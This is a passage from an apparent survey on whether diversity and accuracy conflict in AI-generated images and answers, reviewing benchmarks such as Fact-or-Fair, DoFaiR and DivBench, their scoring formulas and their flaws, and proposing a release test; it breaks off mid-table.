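As the examples of the scientists and the signers showed, more variety can make pictures more accurate or less so. The best argument that variety and accuracy conflict in general is a mathematical proof by Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins*, that the more accurately a model answers a question, the less varied its answers can be.

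### The theorem

Take a question with k possible answers, only one of them correct, such as which of four racial groups in the US has the highest weekly income. A model answers it many times. Its accuracy, a, is the share of its answers that are correct. For variety, Huang and colleagues use entropy, which is higher the more evenly the answers spread over the options:

entropy score = − Σ p_i log p_i / log k

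Here p_i is the share of answers that pick option i. Dividing by log k puts the score between 0, for a model that always gives the same answer, and 1, for a model that picks every option equally often. At accuracy a, the score can be no higher than

[ − a log a − (1 − a) log( (1 − a) / (k − 1) ) ] / log k

The proof fixes the correct option's share at the accuracy, a, so only the division of the remaining 1 − a among the k − 1 wrong options can vary. As a wrong option's share p_j increases, the entropy changes at a rate of −(log p_j + 1). At the maximum, this rate must be the same for every wrong option, because otherwise moving some answers from one to another would raise the entropy. The wrong options therefore have equal shares of (1 − a)/(k − 1), and substituting these into the entropy formula gives the bound.

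With two options and 90% accuracy, the shares are 0.9 and 0.1. Their entropy is 0.325 in natural logarithms, and dividing by log 2 (0.693) gives 0.47. With four options, the three wrong ones get 0.033 each. The entropy is 0.435, and dividing by log 4 (1.386) gives 0.31. Other accuracies give these limits:

| Accuracy | Highest entropy score, two options | Highest entropy score, four options |
|---|---|---|
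| 50% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 70% | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 |

The theorem is correct, and it applies to cases like Gemini's soldiers, where the historical record allows only one answer. Tests on historical images, covered in the next section, have measured such losses of accuracy.

### What the bound leaves out

The proof assumes that only one answer is correct. If m of the k answers are correct, a model can spread its answers evenly over those m and reach an entropy score of log m / log k without error. With four groups, that score is 0.5 if two of them fit the request and 1 if all four do. Every racial group fits the request "a doctor", so the bound disappears for race in that case.

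The proof also measures accuracy and entropy on the same answers. A model can score perfectly on both if it answers factual questions accurately and varies its answers only when a question is open. In Huang and colleagues' own experiment, language models already come close to this.

The Fact-or-Fair benchmark uses 19 US statistics, including life expectancy and rates of employment, crime and diabetes. Objective queries ask which sex or race has the highest or lowest figure. Subjective queries turn the same topics into everyday scenarios in which the model has to choose between groups. Some subjective queries also include material meant to provoke bias, such as news about one group. The team put each objective query to six language models three times and each subjective query 100 times. They also had four image models draw 20 pictures per query and used software to label the faces. In a check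 on 100 pictures, the software got gender wrong about 2% of the time and race about 20%.

The table gives accuracy on the objective queries and fairness on the subjective ones, both out of 100:

| Model | Accuracy, gender | Accuracy, race | Fairness, gender | Fairness, race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 84.4 | 39.8 | 98.5 | 96.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.6 | 54.6 | 98.4 | 96.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 94.4 | 44.4 | 98.1 | 97.7 |
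| Llama 3.2 | 96.7 | 47.2 | 98.7 | 97.2 |
| WizardLM-2 | 96.7 | 44.4 | 99.2 | 97.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 91.1 | 52.8 | 98.8 | 96.4 |
| Midjourney | 48.9 | 25.4 | 99.0 | 76.0 |
| DALL·E 3 | 58.4 | 30.3 | 96.4 | 84.9 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 52.0 | 22.5 | 98.6 | 74.4 |
| Flux 1.1 Pro | 49.1 | 23.5 | 91.7 | 30.4 |

Llama 3.2 answered 96.7% of the factual questions about gender correctly, and its answers to the basic subjective queries had an entropy score of 0.98. For a single set of answers with that accuracy, the bound limits entropy to 0.21. But the two scores come from different questions, so the model could score high on both.

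The image models' accuracy was close to chance, which is 50% for gender and 25% for race. At that accuracy, the bound allows an entropy score of about 1, but the models scored only 0.46 to 0.79 on the objective queries about race. Their outputs could have been more varied without being less accurate, so the theorem explains neither their inaccuracy nor their lack of variety.

#### How the researchers use the curve

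Huang and colleagues plot the bound as a curve and measure how far each model falls short of it, separately for objective and subjective queries. Each comparison is mathematically sound because it uses accuracy and entropy from the same answers, but it is less clear what the distance means. The curve runs from perfect accuracy to random guessing, and a model at either end gets a distance of zero. On factual questions about race, GPT-4o was right 54.6% of the time and fell 43.0 points short of the curve. DALL·E 3 was right 30.3% of the time but fell only 19.4 points short because its answers were more varied, though variety among wrong answers does not help someone who wants a fact.

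The researchers report that on subjective queries, language models' accuracy fell to about chance while their fairness scores rose to nearly 100, and they take this as confirmation of the trade-off. But "accuracy" here means how often the model chose the group with the highest or lowest figure in the statistics. A subjective query has no factual answer, so a model that ignores the statistics hasn't made a mistake. Similarly, Peng and colleagues found that part of the apparent conflict in recommender systems came from how researchers measured accuracy.

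#### Is a random answer a fair one?

A model gets a high fairness score on this benchmark if it chooses between groups at random. Random choice makes sense when nothing relevant distinguishes the people in a scenario, but it makes less sense as a target for pictures. Women hold 9% of US pilot jobs, so a generator that matched this share exactly would get an entropy score of only 0.44.

The fairness score also has a second component, consistency, which is high when the mix of groups stays the same from one query to the next. The published figures fit the formula

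fairness = 1 − (1 − entropy) × (1 − consistency)

so a high value for either component is enough. A model that chose a man in every scenario would show no variety at all, but its perfect consistency would earn it a perfect fairness score. Midjourney's 99.0 for gender owes more to consistency (0.96) than to entropy (0.74).

Flux's fairness score of 30.4 for race looks like an error. The researchers describe it as a steep drop from 81.2 on the objective queries, but their formula gives about 70 when applied to the component scores they publish, 0.57 and 0.30. The same formula reproduces the other 15 fairness scores for image models.

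### When fairness means telling groups apart

Treating groups identically or at random can also produce wrong answers to questions about them. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) studied whether language models recognise such questions, an ability they call difference awareness. Their examples of failure include Gemini recommending Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China, and Claude answering that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. These errors resemble over-diversification in generated images.

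Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. The correct answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each set and treats them alike in the other half. Four sets are descriptive, with questions that facts can settle, such as which of two countries had a higher percentage of Christians in 2010. The other four are normative, with questions that depend on values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party. Because some people will reject the values behind the normative questions, the team advises against averaging the eight results.

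They use two scores:

DiffAware = A / (A + B + C)

CtxtAware = A / (A + D + E)

In the 1,000 questions where the groups differ, A is the number of answers that pick the right group, B the number that pick the wrong one, and C the number that treat the groups alike. D and E are the numbers of answers that pick one group or the other in the 1,000 questions that call for equal treatment. A model that picks the right group 800 times and also favours a group in 400 of the equal-treatment questions scores 0.80 on DiffAware and 800/1,200, or 0.67, on CtxtAware. A model that always chooses equal treatment scores 0 on DiffAware, and one that guesses scores a third on both measures.

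The researchers tested ten models in late 2024. GPT-4o and Gemma 2 9B scored at least 0.95 on older fairness tests but rarely above 0.75 on the new ones. The older tests mostly rewarded equal treatment, and 32 of the 37 the team reviewed counted any difference between groups as unfair. More capable models did better on CtxtAware but no better on DiffAware.

Four instructions to be unbiased, tested on three of the larger models, lowered DiffAware in nearly every case, even on factual questions. A model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would answer that neither sex was when prompted to be fair. Instructions to pay more attention to differences raised DiffAware but lowered CtxtAware. A blanket instruction therefore does involve a trade-off, because it moves every answer in the same direction whatever the question requires. The random rewriting rule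 for images has the same weakness.

The scores also depend on the prompt's wording. *In-Situ Behavioral Evaluation for LLM Fairness, Not Standardized-Test Scores* reports that one model, Phi-4, had DiffAware scores on the asylum questions ranging from 0.46 to 0.75 across 22 prompt formats, so small differences between models on these tests mean little.

#### Judging each question separately

Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, later trained small language models to judge whether answering a question correctly requires distinguishing between groups. Before training, Llama 3 8B classified 88.6% of questions as requiring this, although only 50.2% did. Training raised its accuracy from 11.3% to 72.6% on questions that called for equal treatment and hardly changed it on the others (65.9% to 65.2%). On 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education, the share of appropriate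 answers rose from 39.8% to 77.5%.

The model improved greatly on one kind of question and lost almost nothing on the other, which is good evidence against a fixed trade-off between diversity and accuracy. Part of the improvement came from getting the model to answer, since refusals and vague replies made up 26.8% of its output before training and counted as errors.

The training improved the model's decisions but also made its explanations more harmful. In one example, a model correctly accepted a Catholic diocese's preference for Catholics when hiring a religious education director, but added that Catholics have superior moral understanding. Pan and colleagues then trained the model on safer explanations, which cut the number of such cases by 72.6%. By their description, this last step used prompts from the test set, which could inflate the final results, but accuracy was already 68.2%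 before this step and 68.8% after it.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, changed only the prompt. They had ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, first label a question as calling for equal or different treatment and then use that label to answer it. This method gave the best DiffAware score in 28 of the 40 pairings of a model with one of the four normative question sets. They argue that models can recognise relevant differences but default to equal treatment when they have to judge and answer in one step.

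The labels were often wrong, though. Half of the questions in each set called for treating groups differently, but GPT-5.6 Luna labelled 96.7% of the questions about affirmative action and 10.6% of those about cultural appropriation that way. On two of the four sets, the models' answers were little or no better with the correct labels than with the opposite ones, so better labelling can't explain the gains there. DiffAware alone also can't show whether a model has started to distinguish between groups where it shouldn't.

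### Variety among correct answers

Language models also lose variety when many answers would be equally good. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of this loss to the human ratings that developers use to train chatbots. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and found that raters still tended to prefer the more typical one. When the answers are equally good, training on such preferences changes the model's probabilities as follows:

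π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

π_ref(y) is the probability of answer y before this training and π(y) the probability after it. α is the strength of the raters' preference for typical answers, and β sets how closely the trained model has to stay to the original. Any preference for typical answers makes γ greater than 1. If γ is 5, two equally good answers that the original model gave 60% and 40% of the time come out at 88% and 12%. The model has lost variety without becoming any more accurate, so in principle it can regain that variety at no cost.

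The proposed remedy, verbalized sampling, changes the prompt. For example, a user asks for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one. Across about ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, the method raised diversity in creative writing to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of ordinary prompting. The researchers also report no loss of factual accuracy on commonsense reasoning questions.

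Diversity and accuracy can coexist, as when a model is asked to name a US state. All 50 states are correct answers, so naming more of them introduces no errors. Ordinary prompting kept returning a few states, such as California and Texas. With verbalized sampling, Claude 4 Sonnet's probabilities for the states came close to the frequency of each state's name in a large collection of training text, with a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.12.

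According to *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), verbalized sampling, which asks a model to list answers with their probabilities, does about as well as simply asking for all the answers, or slightly worse. Listing the probabilities may therefore not be the important part. On a set of simple questions with up to 100 answers allowed, GPT-4o achieved 92.8% coverage when asked for all the answers and 87.2% with verbalized sampling. A small Llama model achieved 92.4% and 93.8%, respectively.

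The experiments on verbalized sampling used text, and the method would not necessarily diversify pictures of people, because it is meant to recover the mix in the training data. If most doctors in that data are white men, a model that reproduced the mix would still draw most doctors as white men.

### Where a real conflict remains

Varying the output only for open requests avoids most of the conflict, but some requests are neither clearly open nor clearly constrained. A teacher who asks for "a Roman legionary" may need a historically accurate soldier, who would be a man, while a game designer may type the same words for a fantasy character of either sex. No fixed rate of drawing women serves both groups fully. Suppose 80% of the people who make this request want historical accuracy. If the generator draws a woman half the time, 40% of all the pictures will be wrong for the person who asked.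 If it always draws a man, the historical pictures will be right, but the game designers will never see a woman.

Offering more than one result can help. Wang and colleagues point to Google Translate, which gives two English versions of the Turkish sentence "o bir doktor" because Turkish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she". The user picks the one they meant. An image generator could return both a historical legionary and a fantasy one, each labelled, or ask which the user wants. Neither option works if a program requests a single picture and nobody is there to choose.

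Disputed records put diversity and accuracy in conflict even when the user's purpose is clear. Suppose historians think there is a 70% chance that a ruler had one ancestry and a 30% chance of another. A generator that always draws the more likely ancestry has a 70% chance of being right. If it varies the pictures in proportion to the evidence, the chance falls to 58%, as in Steck's example of the 70:30 film viewer, and with an even split it falls to 50%. Variety therefore lowers the expected accuracy of each picture, but drawing one version every time hides the disagreement. A caption could explain the uncertainty, which a realistic portrait can't convey on its own.

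The conflict is hardest to avoid when one picture has to represent a mixed group whose make-up everyone agrees on. Women are 39% of US doctors, and a picture of five doctors can nearly match that share by including two women, but a portrait of one doctor can't. Representing a smaller minority accurately requires showing more people. Women are 9% of pilots, so a picture with one woman would have to show about 11 pilots to match that share. In a picture of four, including one woman makes the share 25%, nearly three times the real figure, and including none suggests that all pilots are men.

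Random choice can again get the overall share right across many pictures. If each pilot has a 9% chance of being a woman, about 31% of pictures of four pilots would include at least one woman. But a textbook editor with space for only one picture has to decide whether it should show a typical group of pilots or make clear that some pilots are women, and population statistics can't settle that.

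## How are the two failures tested for, and what have the tests found?

To test for over-diversification, researchers need requests with a documented correct answer, such as a request to depict a historical event whose participants are known. Testing for under-diversification requires open requests and enough pictures of each to reveal a pattern. Most audits have used open requests, so there is far more evidence about under-diversification than about over-diversification.

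### DoFaiR and the cost of a diversity instruction

In 2024, Wan and colleagues built a benchmark called DoFaiR to measure how much accuracy a model loses when told to diversify. It has 756 entries, 600 on race and 156 on gender. Each entry lists a historical event, a role in it, the dominant group among the people in that role, and every group that took part.

GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, listed famous events since 1700 from six parts of the world. A program then collected Wikipedia passages about the participants, which GPT-4o used to label the groups. Two student volunteers checked 130 entries and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

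The team asked DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for a picture of the faces of "the representative people" in each role. They then repeated the request with one of two instructions from earlier research. One asked for people "from diverse racial groups", and the other added that anyone can hold the role "irrespective of their skin color or races". FairFace, a widely used face classifier, assigned every face it found to one of seven racial groups and one of two genders.

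Four scores compare each picture with the record. Two of them, for race, are

involved-group accuracy = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly left out) / 7

excess diversity = (groups shown − groups really involved) / 7

Dominant-group accuracy applies the first formula to only the most common group. Involved-group F1 uses the same right and wrong calls as involved-group accuracy but combines them differently.

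A clearly inaccurate picture can score quite well on both accuracy measures. For example, a picture of the signers of the Declaration of Independence might show three white men, a Black man and an East Asian man. It wrongly includes two of the seven groups, so its involved-group accuracy is 71% and its excess diversity is 29%. Flipping a coin for each group would give an involved-group accuracy of 50% on average. The picture's dominant-group accuracy is 100%, because most of the men are white.

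DALL·E 3's results for race were as follows:

| Instruction | Dominant-group accuracy | Involved-group accuracy | Involved-group F1 | Excess diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.38% | 64.90% | 60.03% | 18.98% |
| "from diverse racial groups" | 72.29% | 56.63% | 51.94% | 28.44% |
| "irrespective of their skin color or races" | 72.15% | 56.39% | 51.62% | 31.01% |

DALL·E 3's involved-group accuracy fell by more than eight points under both instructions, too large a drop over 600 entries to be chance. Stable Diffusion's fell less, from 63.70% to 58.56% under one instruction and 60.79% under the other. Averaged over the two instructions, 54.7% of DALL·E 3's race pictures became more diverse, and 63.8% of those became less accurate.

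The paper's headline figures are larger. It reports a 181.66% increase in divergence from the real level of diversity and an 11.03% decrease in accuracy. The increase is the average of four relative changes in DALL·E 3's excess diversity, 50% and 63% for race and 309% and 305% for gender. The gender changes are so large because excess gender diversity started at only 5.22% and rose to about 21%. The same calculation for involved-group accuracy gives a decrease of 11.35%, close to the published figure. The four falls in accuracy were between 6.7 and 8.6 percentage points.

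#### How far to trust the numbers

One row of the gender results is probably a copying error. When instructed to show diverse gender groups, DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion have identical scores on all four measures, to two decimal places. If the DALL·E 3 row is the wrong one, the headline figures are wrong too, but the race results don't depend on that row.

The baseline for race is also odd, because DALL·E 3 showed about 1.3 racial groups too many per picture before anyone told it to diversify. The team used OpenAI's default settings, so the company's rewriter may have been adding ancestries to requests that were supposed to be untouched. If so, the experiment measured only the accuracy lost by adding a second diversity instruction to the first, and understated the total loss. Rewriting can't explain all of the excess, though, because Stable Diffusion has no rewriter and its excess for gender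 was 16.03%, three times DALL·E 3's.

Classifier error could account for some of the excess, because a single misclassified face can add a group to the count. If FairFace misclassifies one face in ten, a picture of ten white people has a 65% chance of appearing to include someone of another race.

The 7% of labels that the volunteers judged wrong matter less for the main result, because they affect the scores both with and without the instructions and so distort the scores themselves more than the drop between them. The request for "representative" people is a separate problem because a picture of typical participants could reasonably leave out a small minority, but the benchmark counts the omission as a mistake.

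The most serious weakness is that the accuracy scores reward leaving groups out. On average, an entry on race lists only 2.3 of the seven groups as involved, so leaving a group out is usually correct. Going by the benchmark's published label counts, a generator that drew only white people for every event would get an involved-group accuracy of 71.7%, higher than any score DALL·E 3 achieved for race, even with the repairs that Wan and colleagues proposed. The generator's excess diversity score would reveal the problem, at −17.9%, so anyone quoting the accuracy scores should quote that score too.

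The experiment also put the diversity instruction in the request. If a user asked for founders "from diverse racial groups", OpenAI's stated policy would be to draw them. DoFaiR is therefore better evidence about what happens when a hidden step adds such words to a user's prompt without checking the facts.

### DivBench and the problem with a combined score

In 2025, Friedrich and colleagues built DivBench, a smaller benchmark that tests for both failures. It has 60 requests: 20 that determine gender, such as "pope" and "actress", 20 that determine race, such as "viking" and "maharani", and 20 that determine neither, such as "farmer" and "professor". The team checked these attributes against Wikipedia and Wikidata, a database of structured facts. For example, a Wikidata query for every king of France returns only men.

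They generated 100 images per request with each of nine models and classified the people with Llava, a model that answers questions about pictures. Two measures from information retrieval then score the results:

precision = correct groups shown / all groups shown

recall = correct groups shown / all groups that should appear

Over-diversification lowers precision, and under-diversification lowers recall. If a model draws popes as both men and women, only one of the two genders is correct, so precision is 0.5, while recall is 1 because men, the required group, appear. If a model draws every doctor as a man, precision is 1 but recall is 0.5, because women should appear as well. The formulas don't specify how many of the 100 pictures must show a group before it counts. This matters because one female pope is a much smaller fault than 50, and one misread face could make a correct set of pictures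 look faulty.

Nearly all the models had high precision. Recall varied widely, and most models, including DALL·E 3, Imagen 3 and every version of Stable Diffusion, showed too narrow a range of people. Adobe's Firefly, the exception, had the highest recall and noticeably lower precision, which fits the images of Black Vikings and Nazi-era soldiers that a journalist got from it in 2024.

Firefly also had the best overall score, F1, which is the harmonic mean of the two measures:

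F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 weights precision and recall equally. A cautious model with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5 has an F1 score of 0.67. A bolder model with 0.8 for both scores 0.80, even though it gets some settled attributes wrong. A common variant, F0.5, gives precision more weight, and the cautious model scores higher on it, 0.83 to 0.80. The ranking depends on a judgement about which failure is worse, and a publisher of history books and an advertising agency would judge that differently.

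Averaging can also hide over-diversification. Every group is correct for an open request, so every model has a precision of 1.00 on those 20 requests. If the average covers all 60 requests, an overall precision of 0.90 means an average of 0.85 on the other 40.

Each label matters because there are so few requests, and several labels are debatable. DivBench lists "olympic medal winner" and "roman legionary" among the requests that determine race, but medallists come from every racial group the benchmark uses, and Rome recruited around the Mediterranean. It lists "sumo wrestler" among the open requests, but professional sumo admits only men. The benchmark's main finding, that most models under-diversify, doesn't depend on these cases, but a small difference between two models could.

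### Deciding what counts as a fact

Both benchmarks assume that someone can say what a correct picture contains. *FAGER* (Lim, Ham and colleagues, 2026) defines a fact as something a viewer can verify objectively from the picture, with the help of reliable sources if necessary. For example, a water molecule must have two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom in a bent arrangement. Textbooks usually colour the oxygen red, but that is a convention, so a picture with blue oxygen is not false. Facts can also depend on the date, as with the Statue of Liberty, which was still copper-brown in 1890.

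The same distinction applies to pictures of people. It is a fact that the signers of the Declaration of Independence were men, but the horned helmets in pictures of Vikings are a convention with no good evidence for it. A test that compared new pictures with familiar ones would therefore mark the helmets as accurate.

FAGER turns the definition into an automatic test. One model lists the facts that a request implies, another describes a reference image, and a third reconciles the two and discards conventions. The system converts what remains into yes-or-no questions about the generated image, ordered from the main subject to fine details. An image-reading model answers each question with "yes" (1 point), "no" (0) or "unknown" (0.5), and the score is the average. The "unknown" option is useful for testing demographic factuality because, for example, a soldier's helmet may hide his face. But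 half a point is generous, since an image in which nothing was legible would score 50%.

To validate FAGER, the team scored real and generated images for the same request and counted how often the real image scored at least as high as the generated one. For 99 historical requests, FAGER passed this test 83% of the time, against 72% and 53% for two older methods. Ties count as a pass, so a method that gave every image the same score would pass every time. The team also compared FAGER with human judgement, but only on ten pairs of product images and ten pairs of cultural images.

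The history scores improved between generations of models. FLUX.1-dev scored 74.58, FLUX.2-dev 76.92 and Google's Nano Banana Pro 87.76. When Lim and colleagues used FAGER's feedback to correct FLUX.1-dev's pictures, the score rose to 81.20, but that score also came from FAGER. The scores cover facts of every kind, from buildings to clothing, so they don't measure how often the people in the pictures were of the wrong race or sex.

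### Later audits of open and historical requests

Image models can misrepresent the past even when no rewriter adds a diversity instruction to the prompt. For *Synthetic History*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025) generated 30,000 pictures with three openly available models, using prompts such as "A person listening to music in the 17th century". FLUX.1 drew too many men cooking in earlier centuries and too many women in education in the 17th and 18th. White people were generally over-represented, but other groups appeared much more often in pictures of religion and farming.

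The test has a weak baseline because it relies on GPT-4o's estimates. The requests name no country, so historical records can't settle who the people should be, and the researchers had GPT-4o estimate a plausible mix for each activity and period. They could check its estimates against real statistics for only three kinds of activity, and for gender and continent but not race. In those checks, the average error was 4.64 percentage points. The researchers call the estimates a coarse approximation and no substitute for historical records.

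They also report over-representation and under-representation separately for each group. These are not the same as over- and under-diversification. Shares always add up to 100%, so if one group's share is ten points too high, the other groups' combined share is ten points too low, whether the model has over- or under-diversified.

Two audits from 2026 show how much the result for an open request depends on its wording. Balestri found that 99.2% of the people GPT Image 1.5 drew for "a human being" were men, compared with 27.5% for "someone". A tester who used only one of these phrases would have misjudged the direction or size of the skew. Gemini Flash 2.5 Image drew mostly women for all four phrases tested, and the classifier labelled none of its 1,600 people Black or Asian.

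In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 56,000 portraits with eight openly available models, four Western and four Chinese. Requests for sad, angry, fearful or disgusted people shifted the portraits towards white, middle-aged men, although emotion does not determine race, age or sex. Young Black women made up 1.3% of the portraits on average, a quarter of the share an unbiased generator would produce. Counting race, sex and age separately would not have revealed the size of that gap.

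These audits used open requests, so they measure under-diversification. DoFaiR and DivBench also tested settled attributes, but only in models released by the end of 2024. Public evidence about over-diversification in the newest commercial models is therefore much more limited than evidence about their defaults.

### How often the classifiers are wrong

Nearly every result so far depends on software that assigns a race and sex to an invented face. Wei and colleagues asked their eight models for pictures of people of a stated sex, race and age, then compared FairFace's labels for 40,000 such pictures with the requests. The labels matched 99% of the time for sex but only 79% for race, which was divided into five groups. Merging the groups that FairFace confused most raised the race match to 88%. Some mismatches may come from the generators, which don't always draw what the request states.

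Latino, Middle Eastern and Indian faces are the hardest to classify by race. *Embedding Arithmetic* (2026) reports that FairFace often labelled Hispanic and Middle Eastern faces Indian, so its researchers dropped both categories. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön did the same, and measured 95.7% accuracy for race on the remaining groups. In a test by Wei and colleagues, 19 human raters were 89% to 97% accurate on white, Black and Asian faces, but they also frequently mixed up Latino, Middle Eastern and Indian faces. A better classifier may not solve the problem, because a person's race often can't be determined from their face alone.

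DoFaiR uses all seven FairFace groups, including the three that people confuse. An instruction to diversify puts more faces from those three groups into the pictures, so part of the measured loss of accuracy could come from misclassified faces. DivBench uses four broader groups, which are easier to tell apart, but a Middle Eastern or Latino person doesn't clearly fit any of them.

Some researchers check a classifier by comparing its results with another's. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić found that FairFace and DeepFace agreed on race in 90.8% of cases and on gender in 95.9%. Agreement is reassuring but doesn't establish accuracy, since both programs may make the same mistakes.

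Classifier errors do the most damage when the failure is rare. Suppose 1% of a generator's historical pictures contain somebody who shouldn't be there. A classifier flags 95% of those pictures, but also wrongly flags 5% of the accurate ones. Among 1,000 pictures it flags about 59, of which 49 or 50 are false alarms, so the failure rate appears to be 5.9%. A tester who knows the classifier's error rates can correct for them:

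true rate = (flagged rate − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that gives (0.059 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05) = 0.01, the right answer. But if the tester believes the false-alarm rate is 4%, the corrected figure is 2.1%, more than double the true rate. It is safer to have people look at all 59 flagged pictures, along with a random sample of the rest to find failures the classifier missed.

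### A sound release test

A developer could combine the strengths of these studies in a test to run before each release. It would start with matched requests that differ mainly in what they settle:

| Open | Settled by the wording | Settled by the facts |
|---|---|---|
| A footballer | A female footballer | A player in the 2022 FIFA World Cup final |
| A politician | An elderly Black politician | A US president of the 19th century |
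| A computer programmer | A white male programmer | One of the first programmers of the ENIAC |

The last column must include people whom a narrow generator would get wrong, such as the ENIAC's first programmers, who were women, or a king of the Asante Empire, who should be Black. Without such cases, a generator that always drew white men could pass the historical part of the test, much as it would do well on DoFaiR's accuracy scores. Each fact needs a source, and the tester should remove or separately score any request on which historians disagree.

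Testers also need to word each request in several ways. Gupta and Brown used five neutral phrasings per occupation to test four versions of Stable Diffusion. They found that the newest version was the least skewed towards men on average but the most sensitive to phrasing.

Requests for scenes without people are a useful control, because OpenAI's early rewriter sometimes added human details to scenes that didn't need them. Onoda and colleagues tried 80 such requests, including landscapes, food and empty rooms, on a model they had trained for racial diversity. People appeared in 1.6% of its pictures, compared with 2.2% for the original model, so the training had not made the model insert people.

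#### Separate scores

The test should report at least three numbers and never average them:

- the share of constrained requests' pictures that contradict a settled attribute
- the distance between the people shown for open requests and the target distribution
- the share of harmless requests that the system refuses

If a test didn't count refusals, a system could avoid historical errors by refusing to draw historical scenes. A single combined score would let a gain on open requests offset false pictures of the past, as the F1 score did for Firefly.

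A picture can contradict the facts because the generator diversified too much or because its default is too narrow. A generator that draws the ENIAC's programmers, who were women, as men has made the second error, and adding exceptions to the diversity rule won't correct it. The tester should therefore record which error each picture shows.

#### With and without the rewriter

To find the source of an error, the tester can send each request to the image model twice, once as the user wrote it and once after rewriting, keeping every other setting the same. Urman and colleagues used this design to trace cultural stereotypes to rewritten prompts. The tester should also save the revised prompts, because the text often shows where the mistake arose:

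| People in the revised prompt | People in the picture | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | The rewriter |
| Correct | Wrong | The image model |
| Not described | Wrong | The image model's default, which the rewriter left in place |

DoFaiR could not make this separation for DALL·E 3 if OpenAI was rewriting every request. Outsiders have the same problem with any product that doesn't let users turn off the rewriter. When a single model reads the request and draws the picture, even the developer may only be able to test the whole system or compare it with a version that has different instructions.

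#### Human reviewers

*Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a good procedure. Two people labelled all 1,200 images independently, one at a time and in random order, without knowing whether the original or the modified model had made each image. The researchers then had GPT-4o label the same images to see whether software could replace the human labellers.

For constrained requests, reviewers need to decide only whether anyone in the picture contradicts the recorded facts, and they can answer "can't tell." This is easier than deciding which of seven races a face belongs to. Some subjects will require a reviewer who knows the period.

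#### How many pictures

Finding no failures in a small test is only weak evidence that a model rarely fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent pictures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence, which is roughly 3/n. For open requests, the tester instead estimates a share, such as the percentage of women. The 95% margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is now the share, and it is widest when the share is 50%.

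| Pictures | Highest failure rate allowed by a clean result | Margin of error for a share near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | ±21.9 points |
| 100 | 3.0% | ±9.8 points |
| 300 | 1.0% | ±5.7 points |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | ±3.1 points |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | ±1.8 points |

DivBench uses 100 images per request, so it can miss an error, such as a historically inaccurate pope, that appears in 3% of pictures. At that rate, a service that draws a million historical pictures a month would produce 30,000 errors.

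Comparing two versions takes more pictures than checking one. A tester needs about 770 pictures with a rewriter and 770 without it to have an 80% chance of detecting, at the usual 5% significance level, that the rewriter raises the failure rate from 1% to 3%.

Repeating a few requests many times is a poor way to estimate how often a system makes historical errors, because the system may get one subject right every time and another wrong every time. If a tester generates ten pictures for each of 30 historical subjects and finds no errors, the 300 pictures suggest a failure rate below 1%. But the test covered only 30 subjects, so the system could still fail on nearly 10% of all subjects. For historical accuracy, testing more subjects is usually better than generating more pictures of the same ones.

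Some of those subjects should be new at each release, because developers can fix known cases one by one. Only requests they haven't seen will show whether the system has learned when to vary the people it depicts. Sergey Brin's estimate in March 2024 that Gemini was "at least 80% better" applied to the test cases Google had already covered.

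## Can a system tell which requests should vary?

Conditional diversification means varying only those attributes that a request leaves open. A system that does this has to decide separately about each person and each attribute. Take the request "Nelson Mandela visiting a female doctor and two patients":

| Person | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Mandela | Man (fact) | Black (fact) |
| The doctor | Woman (stated) | Open |
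| The patients | Open | Open |

As a program, the procedure adds a check on the facts to the earlier random rule:

```
for each person in the request:
    for each attribute (gender, ancestry):
        if the request states it:       keep it
        else if the facts settle it:    write the fact into the description
        else:                           choose at random from the target distribution
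```

The second condition adds the fact to the prompt because an image model that gets no description uses its defaults. Friedrich and colleagues noticed that models do better with words such as "firewoman", which name the sex, than with "pope", which only implies it. *KnowVis* (2026), a benchmark of world knowledge in image models, makes a similar distinction, since a model can follow the wording of a prompt and still miss the knowledge it implies.

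Most of the difficulty is in meeting that condition, because a system can fail to check the facts, or check them and get them wrong. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* left factual questions out of its experiments for a related reason. A wrong answer could mean that a model had missed a relevant difference between groups, or only that it lacked the facts.

### Recalled facts, retrieved facts and plain reasoning

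Wan and colleagues proposed a fix called fact-augmented intervention. Before the image model draws a historical event, a language model identifies which groups took part and adds this to the prompt. One version uses facts the language model learned in training, and the other uses passages retrieved from Wikipedia. They compared both with telling a language model to "think step by step".

They ran all three on DALL·E 3 with a diversity instruction in the prompt. The table gives the accuracy of the groups shown, in percent:

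| Prompt | Race, "from diverse racial groups" | Race, "irrespective of their skin color or races" | Gender, "from diverse gender groups" | Gender, "irrespective of their genders" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity instruction | 64.90 | 64.90 | 78.36 | 78.36 |
| Diversity instruction alone | 56.63 | 56.39 | 71.68 | 69.72 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 64.81 | 62.92 | 70.00 | 71.83 |
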